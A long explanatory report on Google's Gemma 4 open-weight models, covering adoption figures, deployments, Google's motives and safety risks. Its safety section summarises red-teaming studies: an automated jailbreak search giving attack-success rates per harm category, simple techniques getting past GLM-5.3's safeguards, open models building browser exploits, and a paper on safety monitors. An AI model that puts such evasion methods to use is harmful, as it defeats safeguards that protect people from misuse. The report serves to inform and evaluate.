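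The gap between the best American and Chinese open models narrowed late in the year because of much larger models from other companies. Lambert estimated in October that Meta and Reflection had roughly halved it. Ergo was still 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, according to Raschka's figures.

Google has not tried to compete at that size. Siegler, a technology commentator, wrote in August that the American open-model race still felt "wide open", partly because Google hadn't fully committed to it at the frontier. When Gemma 4 came out, Interconnects mentioned rumours of another model with more than 100 billion parameters, but the only general-purpose model Google has added to the family since then is the 12B.

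## Who uses Gemma 4, and why does Google give it away?

Gemma 4 passed 150 million downloads in about two months, but Google hasn't published how many people or companies use it. Documented uses include a health app in India and a language model that one physicist made for Assamese. Google's clearest gain is on Android, where developers can use Gemma 4 to prepare apps for the model that Google builds into phones.

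### What the download counts measure

Google said at the launch of Gemma 4 that earlier Gemma models had together been downloaded more than 400 million times. Six days later its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported more than 10 million downloads for Gemma 4 and more than 500 million for the whole family. In early June, TechNews' *Gemma 4 12B 開放模型釋出，16GB VRM 筆電上就能運行* (2026) reported 150 million for Gemma 4, a figure that probably also came from Google. That works out at about 2.5 million downloads a day since Pichai's post, more than in launch week. On 20 August, Google DeepMind's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that the family had passed a billion downloads.

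Hugging Face published its own counts the same month. Fortune (2026) reported the download counts for Google and Meta, and Constellation Research quoted the counts of derivatives, the models other people have made from a company's originals. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* gave the download count for Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Count | Google | Alibaba (Qwen) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
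| Downloads, company's own figure | Over 1 billion since 2024 (Gemma) | Over 3 billion in six months | – |
| Downloads in 2026, Hugging Face | 418 million | 2,045 million | 227 million |
| Derivatives, company's own figure | Over 100,000 (Gemma) | Over 300,000 | – |
| Derivatives, Hugging Face | 82,506 | 151,448 | About 58,000 |

Hugging Face's figures cover all of Google, so they may include models outside the Gemma family. They also leave out downloads from other sites. Google's total for Gemma rose by about 500 million downloads between early April and late August. That is more than Hugging Face recorded for all of Google in the year up to its August report, so Google probably counts other sites too. It hasn't said which ones or explained its method. According to TNW, a Google engineer said its one billion downloads exclude the copies built into Android and Chrome.

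None of these figures measures the number of users. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that Hugging Face counts file downloads, not requests that a model processes. A company server that restarts ten times a day and fetches the 31B each time adds 3,650 downloads a year. A hobbyist who tries three compressed versions and deletes them the same evening adds three. Downloads can also understate use, because a single copy on a server can serve millions of people.

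Small models also raise a company's download total. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese summary of the Hugging Face report. The *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* from the ATOM Project, Nathan Lambert's campaign for American open models, corrects for this by comparing a model's downloads with those of other models of similar size and age.

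Derivatives are a better sign of serious interest, but many of them have hardly any users. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of all models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Google gave the same figure of 100,000 Gemma variants in April and August, so it is a poor measure of how many people have adapted Gemma 4.

NVIDIA provides one outside measure of Gemma 4 use. Around November, it listed 4 million requests over 30 days to its free online copy of the 31B model, and 286,000 downloads. That is about 133,000 requests a day, though an agent can make dozens of requests for one task. The newsletter AINews (2026) reported only 6.7 million downloads of Gemma 3 in a year, which is hard to reconcile with Google's figure of hundreds of millions unless AINews counted only a small part of the files.

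Token counts from hosting companies would show how heavily the hosted models are used, but would leave out people who run Gemma 4 on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, uses these counts to track open models in general, but has not seen the big cloud companies separate open models from closed ones. Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

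### Lambert's five criteria

In April, Lambert used the Interconnects newsletter to set out five things to check before investing in an open model.

| Criterion | Lambert's reason | Gemma 4 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Performance for its size | Users compare models that run on similar hardware | Close to Qwen3.5-27B |
| Country of origin | Some businesses care whether a model comes from China | United States |
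| Licence | Legal review slows adoption at larger companies | Apache 2.0 |
| Tooling | Popular software often runs a new model slowly or incorrectly at first | Uncertain |
| Ease of fine-tuning | Companies want to adapt a model to their own work | Uncertain |

Anyone can check the first three on the day of release. Tooling takes days or weeks to become stable, and Lambert knew of no group that systematically measured how well models respond to fine-tuning. Earlier Gemma models had a poor record on both. Qwen 3.5 had problems too, and a month and a half after its release it was only starting to work well in the tools researchers use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

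Lambert predicted that Gemma 4's success would depend entirely on ease of use, and that a 5 to 10% difference on benchmarks wouldn't matter. Many companies would try it because it was strong enough, small enough and suitably licensed. But researchers had built their methods and datasets around Qwen, and Lambert doubted that many other developers had the patience to catch up.

### Did ease of use decide the outcome?

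Developers ran into problems. The standard version of llama.cpp could not convert the drafters that Google released in May, and a common LoRA recipe silently skipped the missing value weights in five layers of the 26B-A4B. Gemma 4 also has its own version of the standard layer that multiplies numbers by weights. In *AssameseLM-E2B*, Phukan (2026) reports having to replace these layers with ordinary ones before training to make E2B compatible with the usual LoRA library.

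Other software worked well enough for demanding research. In *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) ran the 12B and E2B models through vLLM, with spoken input and thinking turned on. Thinking wasn't available for Qwen3.5-9B in the same set-up. In August, Google published a collection called Awesome Gemma, with set-up guides for vLLM, Ollama and LiteRT and recipes for fine-tuning.

Lambert was probably right that benchmarks wouldn't decide Gemma's adoption. Gemma downloads kept growing while the 31B model fell from 29th to 84th on Arena. Ease of use may not be the cause, because the new licence, the American origin and the small sizes could explain the growth equally well. To separate these explanations, someone would have to fine-tune several models of one size on the same tasks and compare the results and the effort.

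Derivative counts are weak evidence that people adapt Google's models. Qwen had 4.9 times as many downloads as Google on Hugging Face but only 1.8 times as many derivatives. However, Google's derivatives include those of earlier Gemma models, and some may be compressed copies with no new training. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* places Google among the five leading developers by share of fine-tuned models in 2025, with Qwen first and still gaining. It leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

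### An Assamese model on one graphics card

Phukan, a physicist at Moran College in the Indian state of Assam, adapted E2B to Assamese. The language uses nearly the same script as Bengali, which is far more common online, so general models tend to mix in Bengali words and grammar. Gemma's tokenizer also breaks Assamese words into many pieces, which slows the model down.

Phukan trained a new tokenizer on Assamese text and added its entries to Gemma's vocabulary. A sample sentence of 16 words then took 24 tokens instead of 43, or 44% fewer. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of "nearly 500%" against other small models, which can't be right, since a 100% reduction would leave no tokens.

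Phukan then had to train the model to use the new tokens. LoRA normally leaves the embedding table unchanged, so Phukan trained the table in full and used LoRA for the attention and feed-forward weights. The training text came from about 100 digitised books, news sites, Wikipedia and web collections, with Bengali text filtered out. The training ran on a single 48 GB workstation card.

After further training on questions and instructions, the model scored 96.7% in a test of answering from supplied documents. It also declined every question whose answer wasn't in the documents. These are Phukan's own tests, but the project shows that one person can adapt Gemma 4 at modest cost to a language that large companies neglect.

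### Simulated psychotherapy

Rizzi and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could help train psychotherapists. They had models play a patient, a trainee therapist and an expert supervisor in 2,100 Italian-language sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Each patient was based on a published clinical case and had depression, generalised anxiety or borderline personality disorder.

A session had five steps:

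1. The patient and the trainee talked for 31 turns.
2. The trainee chose one of four diagnoses.
3. The supervisor read the transcript, scored the trainee and gave feedback.
4. The trainee confirmed or changed the diagnosis.
5. The trainee picked the five most important symptoms from a list of 35.

The 12B and E2B were each used in a text version and a speech version, which accounted for 1,200 of the sessions. In the speech version, the model received the other speaker's audio directly, and separate software read its written reply aloud. Both Gemma models ran on one 46 GB graphics processor. The other sessions used two Qwen models and a Gemini model that can generate speech itself.

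The supervisor's feedback made diagnoses more accurate in five of the seven set-ups, and larger models identified symptoms better. The trainees' scores are harder to trust. The researchers used ratings of 1,264 recorded sessions to instruct the model to be only as competent as real clinicians learning the method, yet the supervisor rated it above human level in most set-ups. Either the model couldn't play a mediocre therapist or the supervisor rated it too highly. In the Gemma sessions, the same model played both trainee and supervisor, so it was rating its own work. No human trainees took part, so the study can't show whether practising with Gemma 4 makes anyone a better therapist.

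### Health records in India and other deployments

The largest named deployment is in Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health app from India's National Health Authority with over 100 million Android downloads. According to Farabet and Lacombe, the authority uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records that people can share with doctors and hospitals. Google doesn't disclose how many people have used this feature. It also gives no error rate, which is important if a model can misread a dose or a test result.

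Google also cites NASA and two start-ups, Satlyt and Starcloud, which run Gemma in orbit to analyse images and save transmission capacity, but it doesn't say which version they use. The state licensing project in Ukraine that Google mentioned when it launched Gemma 4 must have used an earlier generation, since it was already running by then.

### Google's own derivatives

Google also built EmbeddingGemma 2 on Gemma 4. It turns a text, image, sound or video into a list of 768 numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. A photo app can store one list per picture, convert the words "dog on a beach" in the same way, and show the pictures whose lists are most similar.

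In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe building the model from the weights of a pre-trained Gemma 4 model. They let each token draw on the whole input instead of only the text before it. They kept the audio encoder from E2B and E4B unchanged and trained the small vision encoder further. They also trained the new model to imitate Gemini Embedding 2, a larger closed model. The new model has 744 million parameters, of which a text-only app needs to load 271 million.

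The team removed the separate lookup table for per-layer embeddings and found that their search model performed better without it. The table may still be useful in E2B, which generates text instead of searching. This is one of the few published experiments on that part of the design.

DiffusionGemma is a derivative of Gemma 4 that drafts a whole block of text at once instead of one token at a time. It and CellGemma, a drug-response derivative from December, give Google a practical reason to maintain Gemma 4 regardless of what outside developers do with it.

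### Google's reasons

Google has explained only in general terms why it gives Gemma away. In its open-source announcement, it described open technology as "good for our company" as well as for users and the world, and cited Android and the cloud software Kubernetes as precedents. It didn't explain how it would recover the cost of Gemma.

The evidence is strongest for Android. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) explained that code for Gemma 4 also works with Gemini Nano 4. Developers could therefore start months before phones with the new model went on sale, and Google would have more apps ready when the phones launched. Google needs small, efficient models for its phones anyway, so publishing the weights costs it relatively little extra.

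There is also good evidence that Google uses Gemma to promote its cloud business. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) offered the models to cloud customers on launch day. *Accelerating Telecom Innovation*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, describes telecom models that AT&T and others built on Gemma, and recommends Google Cloud's computers and tools for developing them further. But the Apache licence lets customers take the weights to any other provider, and Google hasn't published any revenue it attributes to Gemma.

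In a Harvard lecture, Lambert gave a general business reason for supporting open models: large companies want to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products used together, such as printers and ink. If ink becomes cheap, people buy more printers. A company that rents out computers or supplies phone software can likewise benefit when good models are free. The argument only partly fits Google, because it also sells access to Gemini and loses sales when customers switch to a free Gemma model. That may be why Google has kept the Gemma family small enough for local hardware.

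Google may also want to build loyalty among developers. Engineers who know Gemma's tools may choose Gemini when they need a larger model, much as familiarity has helped Qwen. Google has published nothing on how often this happens.

Some supporters see Gemma mainly as an answer to China. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The Consumer Choice Center's *Google's New Open Model Is a Win for Consumers* praised a model Google released in June that writes in blocks, evidently DiffusionGemma, as the kind of leadership American companies had to reclaim. The group campaigns on the issue, and its view isn't evidence of Google's intentions.

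Google also has a political interest in open weights. In July, 25 companies signed a letter urging lawmakers to address harms from open models through legal and commercial frameworks instead of sweeping restrictions. Google did not sign, but Greenberg, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, quotes Pichai endorsing the letter on the company's behalf. Pichai pointed to Gemma and to Google's long use of open-source software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the letter, saying he wanted the United States to win.

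### The model that didn't appear

In April, Interconnects mentioned rumours of another Gemma 4 model, a mixture of experts with over 100 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights would take up at least 50 GB, which fits on one H100 but not on a consumer graphics card. Such a model would have departed somewhat from the family's focus on local hardware, though it would still have been far smaller than the leading Chinese models.

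It had not come out by late 2026. Hugging Face's report names the main original American models above 100 billion parameters from January to July. According to Wallstreetcn, they are Inkling, Nemotron 3 and Trinity Large. On 23 November, the home page of Google DeepMind's Gemma documentation still directed people who wanted to try Gemma 4 online to the 31B model.

The rumour may have been wrong, or Google may have trained the model and not released it. A stronger free model would compete more directly with Gemini, which gives Google a reason to hold it back, but the model could also have performed poorly or failed a safety review. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

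## What are the safety risks of releasing the weights?

Google can't withdraw Gemma 4, monitor how people use their copies or make anyone install a safer version. It says the models rarely broke its content rules in testing, but it hasn't published the violation rates or any results on dangerous capabilities. An independent study found Gemma 4 31B harder to misuse than earlier Gemma models. In 2026 people worried most about open-weight models that can carry out cyberattacks, but the evidence for that danger comes from models much larger than any Gemma.

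### What Google gave up

A company that runs a closed model can look for misuse, block users, fix a safeguard when someone gets around it, and take the model offline. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

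The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the Gemma Team remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can monitor the copies it hosts and look at modified versions that people post publicly, but it can't monitor a copy on an offline laptop. If someone discovers a serious flaw, Google can publish a corrected model, but the old one will stay in circulation. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because users can rely on a model that won't change.

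### What Google says it tested

Google's safety policies for Gemma 4 cover five kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit material, hate speech, and harassment. The Gemma Team filtered the training data, trained the models to follow these policies, and then checked them with automated tests and human evaluators. It ran all the tests without safety filters, the separate programs that screen requests and answers in a finished product. This is the right way to test open weights, because people who download the model get it without Google's filters.

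The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* reports "minimal policy violations" for text and image prompts at every model size. It also describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals. It doesn't mention results for spoken prompts, although three of the five models accept sound.

Without numbers, readers can't tell whether "minimal" means one violation in 50 prompts or one in 10,000. The number of prompts matters too. If a model breaks the rules 1% of the time, the chance that a test of 300 prompts catches no violation at all is

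0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%,

so even a perfect result on 300 prompts can't rule out a rate just under 1%. The model card from Google DeepMind repeats the claims almost word for word and adds no rates. On its product page, Google uses the safety paragraph to describe the security of its infrastructure, which has little to do with what the models will answer.

A model's dangerous capabilities are separate from its willingness to answer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These include thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. The Gemma Team says it upheld the framework's commitments, but doesn't say which thresholds it tested for or how close any model came to one. It cites the original 2024 framework,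 which Google DeepMind had updated at least twice by the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

That assessment is in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Gemma 4 seems to have no equivalent. Google may have considered one unnecessary because Gemma 4 is presumably weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. But Google can use filters and monitoring with a Gemini model, so deciding that Gemini is safe to offer doesn't automatically mean that a weaker model is safe without them.

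Another American developer, Reflection, has published more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the effect of its Beam model as "Limited" in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For biology, Reflection ran each automated test three times at the highest reasoning setting. On one test, it also calculated accuracy with refusals left out. That figure is especially useful for an open model because it comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge than its tendency to refuse. Reflection was testing its own product, but outsiders can at least examine the method.

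### An independent test of four generations

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) is the most detailed outside evaluation of Gemma 4. Mitra used a program that searches for prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. It starts from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and varies their phrasing and disguise. The program sorts the attempts into 288 slots by type of approach, disguise and harm, and keeps the highest-scoring attempt in each. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges the answers.

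Mitra ran three searches per model, each with about 10,000 attempts. The success rate is the share of the attacks kept at the end that drew a harmful answer. It measures how well a model resists a persistent attacker, and would greatly overstate how often ordinary use produces a harmful answer.

| Successful attacks (%) | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
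| Original requests, no search | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| After the search, all categories | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Copyright | 20.4 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 25.0 |

Gemma 4 has the lowest overall attack success rate, and its biggest improvement over Gemma 3 is in cybercrime. More than half the misinformation attacks still succeed. The copyright average is misleading because one search succeeded 69% of the time and the other two only 3%.

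Mitra also replayed attacks from the other generations on Gemma 4, and between 1.4% and 2.8% of them drew a harmful answer. Few attacks carried over between any two generations, so the low rate is weak evidence that Gemma 4 is more robust in general.

Three searches per model are too few for firm conclusions. Every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search against Gemma 4, but chance alone would separate the two groups completely 10% of the time, in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The judge, a small model, is another weakness. When Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 answers that the judge had called harmful, the larger model agreed on 34. The comparison is also between Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma 3 27B would have been closer in size.

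The paper's first version, from June, counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless. By that measure Gemma 4's rate is 33.9%, nearly three times the corrected figure, but the four generations rank in the same order.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is also mildly favourable to Google, because Gemma 4 31B answered fewer of the paper's test requests than Alibaba's older Qwen3-32B.

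Both studies tested the model as Google released it. Their results are useful to a company that wants to put Gemma 4 in a product, but they don't show what someone could do with an altered copy. The missing results on dangerous capabilities would be more useful for judging that.

### Did dropping the use policy raise the risk?

Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation without Google's prohibited use policy. One argument that this hardly matters is that the policy would probably not deter the people who would do the most harm. A fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract, and Google couldn't detect the breach anyway. The policy also didn't change the model. Gemma 3 came with the policy but gave more harmful answers than Gemma 4 in Mitra's tests.

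The opposing argument is that the old terms gave Google power over people it could identify. Google could end a company's permission to use Gemma without waiting for a prosecutor, and it could act against harmful but legal conduct. It has given up that power over downloaded copies of Gemma 4. Other developers evidently see some value in such terms. Amazon attached an acceptable use policy to its open-weight model Ergo in December, according to an Interconnects podcast.

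There is little direct evidence for either side, since no developer had sued over such terms when Henderson and Lemley studied them in 2024. The threat of a lawsuit can deter misuse even if no one sues, but it mainly deters businesses with a reputation and money to lose. Dropping the policy therefore probably increased the risk of legal but harmful commercial uses somewhat, and the risk of serious crime very little.

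### The dispute over cyberattacks

Five days after Gemma 4 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find software flaws and build working attacks by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Some commentators concluded that an equally capable open-weight model would be a disaster.

Nathan Lambert replied the same week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He pointed out that people had issued similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to match a closed model's abilities, which would give defenders time to fix their software. He roughly guessed that running a model like Mythos would take a hundred H100 processors and cost $10,000 a day, far more than most people who could download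 the files could afford. He also argued that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them, because others would keep building them.

Lambert accepted that cybersecurity might be the point at which releasing weights becomes morally "grey", and he didn't know how quickly the most important software could be fixed.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in early September, only five months after the Mythos announcement, and Lambert himself thinks the model has reached the Mythos level. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from such comparisons, but they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

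Two research groups have estimated how far open models trail in cybersecurity.

| Estimate | Best open model tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for 2025 | – | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and uses an index of cyber tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) measure the lag by counting back from October to March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI instead counts the time between the releases of two comparable models. Because the methods differ, the higher figure in October is not evidence that the gap had widened since July.

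The argument that misuse is too expensive has also weakened. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Buying a model's output from a hosting company is much cheaper than running one's own servers, although the company could notice the misuse and cut the customer off.

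In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry maintains its software. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker must also get victims to visit a prepared website.

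The October disclosures don't settle the argument. Closed models can find such flaws too, and defenders are often already repairing the flaws that are disclosed. Evidence that attackers succeeded more often because they used open models would be much stronger.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further than Lambert and wants American companies to release more open models, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. But Saxe accepts that attackers can make open models more useful to themselves than closed ones, where security teams would catch them. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the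 Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies believe it is no longer possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users.

### How much of this applies to Gemma 4?

Very little of the evidence on cyberattacks covers models the size of Gemma 4 31B. AISI's published results cover GLM-5.2, which is 24 times as large, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 50 times as large. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 on average. Gemma 4 31B would probably not get as far because it is much weaker at long computer tasks, but this is an inference rather than a published test result.

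Small models are more plausible tools for misuse that needs only fluent text, such as scam messages or false news. Their size helps the attacker because they run on an ordinary graphics card, with no hosting company to notice the misuse. Mitra's misinformation results also suggest that Gemma 4 would often comply with such requests. However, Lambert argues that misinformation has bottlenecks other than writing the text, and Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming how attackers work.

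The extra risk from Gemma 4 also depends on what else people can download. In April, Qwen3.5-27B was already a close equivalent, and by December newer models of similar size were much better at command-line work. Lambert guesses that most hacking ability comes from coding skill. If so, the small models of 2027 may raise the questions that only very large ones raise now, and Google will need to publish more about the next Gemma than it did about this one.

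### What safety researchers gain

Researchers who only see a model's answers can't tell why it refused a request. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tried to measure the "depth" of Gemma 4 E2B's refusals on biosecurity questions, which required the model's weights. Two models might decline in the same words, for example, while only one of them is internally assembling the dangerous answer. The project recorded E2B's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This second, smaller network breaks each set of activations into its 32 strongest components, which researchers can then try to connect with particular ideas.

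The project calculated its depth score for E2B and a Gemma 2 model. For three models from other companies, it compared only the visible answers to the same 75 prompts. It built the E2B autoencoder during a hackathon, so the results are preliminary, but it published the network for others to check.

Open weights also let outsiders test findings about closed models. Anthropic's researchers had reported that Claude's internal representations of emotions are arranged in a way that resembles a model psychologists use for human emotions. Nobody outside Anthropic could run that analysis on Claude, but *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated it on a Gemma model with the same 171 emotion words. The main dimension accounted for 26.7% of the variation among the representations, compared with about 27% in Claude, although some other patterns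 were weaker.
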